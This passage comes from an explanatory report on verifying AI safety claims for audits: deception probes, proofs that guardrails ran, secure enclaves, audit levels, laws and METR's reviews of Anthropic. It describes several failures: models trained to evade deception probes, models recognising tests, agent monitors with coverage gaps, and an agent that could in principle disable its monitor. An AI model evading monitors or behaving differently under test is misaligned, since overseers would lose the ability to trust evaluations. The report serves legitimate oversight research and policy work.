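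1 − (1 − 0.066)²⁰ ≈ 75%

chance of getting at least one result of 0.5% or lower, and it could prove that result honestly.

These choices multiply, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out for experiments in general. Five probes, four layers, three thresholds and three sets of conversations give 180 possible results. More elaborate claims about a model's internals can be even less stable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared many defensible ways of analysing which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and found that 73% of pairs of analyses reached different conclusions. The most common conclusion was that the early layers produce the behaviour, and the next most common was that the late layers do.

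Committing in advance and letting the auditor choose both help, but to different extents.

| Choice | If the company commits in advance | If the auditor chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and training labels | The company can't switch later, but may already have tried many | The company can't pick a favourable probe, but the labels may still be poor |
| Layer and threshold | The company can't adjust them after seeing the result | The company can't tune them, but the error rates may still be unknown |
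| Conversations | The company can't drop awkward ones later, but may have picked easy ones | The company can't pick easy ones, but they may not resemble real use |
| Which run to report | This helps only if the company must register every run and report it | The auditor sees every run it orders, but not the company's private ones |

A commitment does little to stop a company from testing privately first. The company could try all 180 combinations, commit to the most favourable one, and run it again for the auditor. If the good result was luck, testing on fresh conversations chosen by the auditor would probably reveal that. But a probe that consistently misses this model's lies would miss them in the new conversations too.

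Training can have a similar effect without any intent to cheat. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that developers respond to bad behaviour during training by changing the data or going back to an earlier version. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can select for a model that only looks good on the measure the developer is watching. If that measure were a deception probe, the final model might set it off less often without being more honest. Freezing the probe and the final weights before the audit would not undo this. Apollo wants developers to record these decisions and share the record with outside reviewers, and it plans to offer such reviews itself.

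The company can also say in advance how it will interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering a limit of 0.5% would keep a company from later calling 1% reassuring, but it wouldn't make the probe more accurate.

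### Proving that a safety filter ran

The clearest published example of how a computation can be correct without the model being safe involves a filter rather than a probe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who runs an AI agent online and says that its replies are checked by a guardrail, which is software that looks for unsafe or false messages. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running, and the developer wants to keep the agent's design secret.

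In their system, the developer starts a public program containing the guardrail in an enclave and then loads the private agent, whose messages must pass through the program. For each reply, the enclave system signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The researchers built a version for a Telegram chatbot, which took about a third longer to respond. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could have run the agent. They simulated 210 attacks by altering the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply, and the checks caught all of them.

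A valid report is therefore good evidence that the public program handled the reply, but not that the reply is safe. On a public set of chats, Llama Guard 3, the filter Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe messages it missed could still carry a valid report. A dishonest developer could also look for ways around the guardrail, since it is public. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

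Their prototype also leaves part of the filtering unproved. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, which the program in the enclave contacted over the internet. The signed report shows that the program was built to request a verdict from that service, but users have to trust that the service runs the right model.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proofs for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly. They expect most casual users to rely on the wider community to judge which guardrails meet that standard. They think honest developers would benefit most, because these developers could show that they use the safety measures they advertise.

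### Why verification is still worth having

A proof of the computation would save auditors from checking it themselves, which can be very hard. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers, rather than language models, to simulate a company that sometimes answered an auditor's query with a model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Auditors with access to every layer still averaged an AUROC of only about 0.7. A valid proof would establish that the response came from the auditor's input, and the auditor could spend the time on the probe's labels and error rates instead.

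A verified number can also be useful without being conclusive. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can be one useful tool among many in an audit, which they call the "weak hope". They think current methods are far from achieving the "strong hope", that lie detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that helps an auditor decide which transcripts to read can be worth using even if it is often wrong.

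Verification would also make mistakes easier to correct. Cooney and colleagues could find the threshold error because the earlier researchers had released their code, and could measure its effect because the model was open. If the model were secret, an auditor who found such an error in a published probe could ask the company to repeat the test on the same committed weights with the right threshold. Any change in the result would then come from the correction, not from a different model.

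## Where would such evidence fit in the audits that companies now undergo?

No AI law appears to require a zero-knowledge proof or a signed report from an enclave. Outside evaluators mostly read documents, interview staff and run tests, on terms the company has agreed to. A verified result could show them that a figure in a safety report came from the model and test the report names. It would do much less to settle the doubts raised in the most detailed recent reviews, because those doubts are mainly about what the evidence means.

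### What the laws require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though the article doesn't mention them.

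Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

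The word "appropriate" causes difficulty because, under the code, it can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each phrase.

| Phrase in the code | Proposed access | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
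| The state of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A model that is much more capable than the last |
| More innovative processes | White-box, with comprehensive information | A very large jump in ability, a release that depends on the test result, or tools that can protect the weights |

On this reading, a company could meet the "best practice" standard without letting an evaluator see any activations, which the evaluator would need to check the deception-probe figure. Enclaves matter in the last row because they could make white-box access acceptable to a company that would otherwise refuse it. The mapping is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

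American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to involve any. Developers may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify what they remove as far as they can. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

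Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Verified results could fit naturally into these audits, because an outsider will have to examine each company's claims every year. But auditors can instead rely on documents, interviews and the company's own test results.

Of these laws and codes, only the EU code appears to mention access to a model's internals. A company could still volunteer a proof or a signed report as evidence, but it would have no official guidance on how much weight a regulator or auditor should give that evidence.

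### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most detailed scrutiny still happens by agreement. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of one part of an Anthropic safety report. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The public received a redacted version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and says that none altered its conclusions.

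METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it credited this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

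The table shows how far verified computation could have helped.

| Doubt | Could verified computation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Did the figures come from the models and tests named in the report? | Mostly, if Anthropic had committed to the models and test files beforehand |
| How well does the monitoring work? | Partly, by confirming its score on a fixed set of cases |
| Are the models too limited to cause a catastrophe? | Partly, by confirming test scores, but not that the tests brought out the models' full abilities |
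| Would the methods detect hidden misalignment? | No |

The first doubt follows from METR's limited access. A reviewer who has only a report can look for gaps in its reasoning, but can't check its figures against the original records. Verified computation would help most with checking those figures.

A correct figure may not be enough to assess a monitor. Suppose a company stages 100 incidents in which a model misbehaves, and its monitor catches 80. An enclave could sign that result without releasing the transcripts. The public would have good evidence for the 80% figure, but wouldn't know whether the 20 missed incidents were subtle or obvious. Someone would have to read those transcripts to find out, as METR could with the examples it saw.

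The last doubt was the most serious, and a proof wouldn't have addressed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case even a perfectly executed test could mislead.

### Evaluators inside the company

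A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants trusted outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

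Anthropic soon used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

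A zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation on Anthropic's records gave a certain number without revealing them, but not that the number was a good measure of faster research or that the records were complete. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. METR also found some of the redactions hard even to describe without giving away the secret, so the statement to be proved might itself be too sensitive to publish.

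Deeper access let METR reach a more precise judgement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

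People with inside access to a company can also find weaknesses in how it monitors its AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks spent testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. They had access to the company's code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to estimate what share of the agents' work the system covered and find out whether an agent could in principle disable it. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

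A signed record could have shown that the monitor ran on a particular conversation, but it would have been far less useful for finding conversations that never reached the monitor. To find those, an auditor needs to know how the company's systems fit together, and reading the code and talking to engineers are good ways to learn this.

Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to treating a proved number as proof of safety, but a weaker one to more modest uses, such as checking which model a company tested, where the claim is already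 clear enough to verify.

### Which audits would need proofs?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by AVERI, the nonprofit that later took part in the double-blind pilot, has the most developed plan for using this kind of evidence. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how confident an auditor can be. The costs are very rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

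| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | Technical evidence about models and computing | Ready when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access and a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, sample logs, staff interviews | Repeated company tests, and statistical fingerprints to compare the audited model with the one on sale | Early to mid-2026 |
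| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models | Cryptographic records of training and computing | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, staff and buildings, with short-notice inspections | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and destructive tests of sample chips | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cryptographic records and attested hardware belong to higher levels, which it doesn't yet recommend for any company.

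This order makes sense if the technology is meant to catch a dishonest company, because proofs and signed reports are most valuable where the auditor can no longer assume good faith. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather more evidence themselves but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should withstand a wealthy and determined cheat.

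But an enclave can also protect an auditor's test questions, which is useful even when the company is honest. The double-blind pilot used one for a test that was otherwise close to ordinary black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for secure test environments to stop companies from observing or influencing tests. Auditors have a reason to use enclaves at levels well below AAL-4, though an enclave alone wouldn't raise an audit to AAL-4.

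A valid result can also mislead if it covers too small a part of the company, which the paper calls an abstraction error. A developer might prove that a probe rarely fires on its best-known public model while its engineers use a riskier one internally, or it might change the filters around a model after the audit. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole and withdraw their conclusions automatically when important conditions change.

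Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or might carry out such audits, so they stand to gain from more auditing. The levels may still be sound, but nobody has yet shown that a company can pass through all four at the estimated costs.

### How risky is it to let an auditor read activations?

Companies often refuse deeper access on security grounds. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert try to make this argument more precise in a report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The report draws on three workshops and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Its matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to different risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

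| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Lasting changes to the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read replies | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read weights and activations | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change weights and activations | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The second row covers probes but doesn't distinguish an evaluator who can copy the weights from one who receives only a probe's summary result. An auditor or company using the matrix would have to rate the narrower access separately, and Hurel and colleagues expect users to adjust the ratings to their own circumstances.

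The last row covers both steering a model by changing its activations and making permanent changes to its weights, such as adding a hidden backdoor. Temporary changes to a separate copy of the model wouldn't affect the version that customers use, so the high rating for lasting changes may overstate the risk of a steering experiment in an enclave.

The report recommends guarding against theft with enclaves and with ordinary measures such as recording what evaluators do, screening them and requiring them to destroy data afterwards. These measures mainly protect the company.

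Relying on people's good behaviour is risky. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An enclave that never released the weights would have made this much harder. But the ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft. Google also supported the project, and AI developers took part in the workshops. Developers know the risks well but have an interest in how strict access rules become.

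Researchers, governments and companies now broadly agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can reduce the risks of granting it. They still have to decide what access each test needs, and someone has to build systems that companies will use.

### When is a locked room enough?

Other industries give outsiders access to valuable secrets without advanced cryptography. Before a merger, for instance, a buyer may send a "clean team" to examine confidential files in a "clean room". The team's members take no part in decisions where what they learned would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues list similar measures for AI evaluations, including reading rooms on company premises, escorts, background checks and accounts that expire automatically.

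| Arrangement | Works well when | Falls short when |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with penalties | Both sides would lose more by breaking it than they could gain | A leak would do damage that no payment could repair |
| Secure room on company premises | The evidence consists of documents, code or transcripts | The auditor's test questions must stay secret from the company |
| Vetted evaluators among the staff | The company cooperates and the public trusts the evaluators | The company might deceive its guests, or rivals need to check the result for themselves |
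| Enclave | Both sides have secrets, and both trust the hardware | Someone with access to the machine has a strong reason to attack it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Many outsiders need to check one well-defined number | The evidence needs human judgement |

The easiest way to check the deception-probe figure may be to send a trusted person to rerun the probe. With employee-like access, an evaluator could also read the training labels, look at flagged conversations and ask why the company chose its threshold. This would answer more questions than a proof of the 1% figure, and nobody would have to build new software for a test that the company might run only once.

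The evaluator still has to know that the company's systems are running the right model. With access to code and staff, the evaluator can look for signs of a substitution, and the company would have to involve more of its staff to hide one. This may be enough for a routine audit of a company with a reputation to lose, though deception would still be possible.

Everyone else, however, has to trust the evaluator. A regulator in Brussels, an auditor in Illinois and a safety institute in Asia might each want to send their own people. A proof would let all of them check the same file without visiting the company, and check it again years later. This advantage grows as more organisations need the result and fewer of them trust the same evaluator.

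A company can also refuse access, and proofs and enclaves don't help then because the company has to run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do. It also calls for independent mediators to settle disputes quickly, so that a company can't delay an audit by arguing over what the auditor may see.

### Agreements between states

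Trust is lowest between rival governments, which may want to know whether both sides are following the same rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that a state may deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show that its dangers are manageable. To verify such a rule, inspectors would have four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
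2. Confirm the test results and other required properties of those models.
3. Account for the use of all known AI data centres.
4. Check that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A proved test score would help with the second task, but it would reveal nothing about a model a state had trained in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even for a declared model, someone would still have to decide whether a low score means the danger is acceptable.

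One proposal combines six largely independent layers of evidence. One layer uses security features in AI chips, including confidential computing. Two use separate devices that would intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. If a state defeated the chips' security, the other layers might still expose it.

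The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, because states already use similar methods. Their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how well those people could keep it secret. Baker and colleagues expect the chips and devices to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progress substantially. They base their conclusion that all six layers could eventually work on analysis, a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not on a trial between rival states.

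### Who would run such a system?

Any auditor paid by the companies it examines has a reason to please them. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow companies to pay at the lower levels, with rules on disclosure and on the auditor's other sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay. Proofs would make an auditor less tempted to misreport a number, but it could still be tempted to choose an easy test.

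Someone also has to keep the list of expected measurements for the model and its software. The company knows these values best, but it is also the party being audited. A public log, like the one *Attestable Audits* proposes, would stop a company from quietly changing an old value. Someone would still have to determine which entry matched the model customers were using, and do so again after every update.

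Liability is harder to settle when the evidence depends on other firms' hardware. An ordinary contract can hold an auditor responsible for leaking secrets. But if the weights leaked through a flaw in a processor, the auditor might have done nothing wrong, and the chip maker might never have promised that the processor would resist that kind of attack. The parties would have to agree beforehand who bears the loss and who corrects an audit that relied on a false signature. Auditors also want legal protection for good-faith testing, which *Frontier AI Auditing* supports only for those who follow established good practice.

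Few people have all the skills needed to check the deception-probe figure. It could take one specialist who understands probes, another who can read the equations in a proof and a third who knows how enclaves fail. A lead auditor could hire separate firms, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, but would still need to understand how their findings fit together. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

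The company's own staff may be just as scarce. Lawyers have to approve what the company shares, engineers have to prepare the model, and security teams have to check the auditor's code. Privacy law may restrict some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. In the double-blind pilot, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use shared standards, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate every detail.
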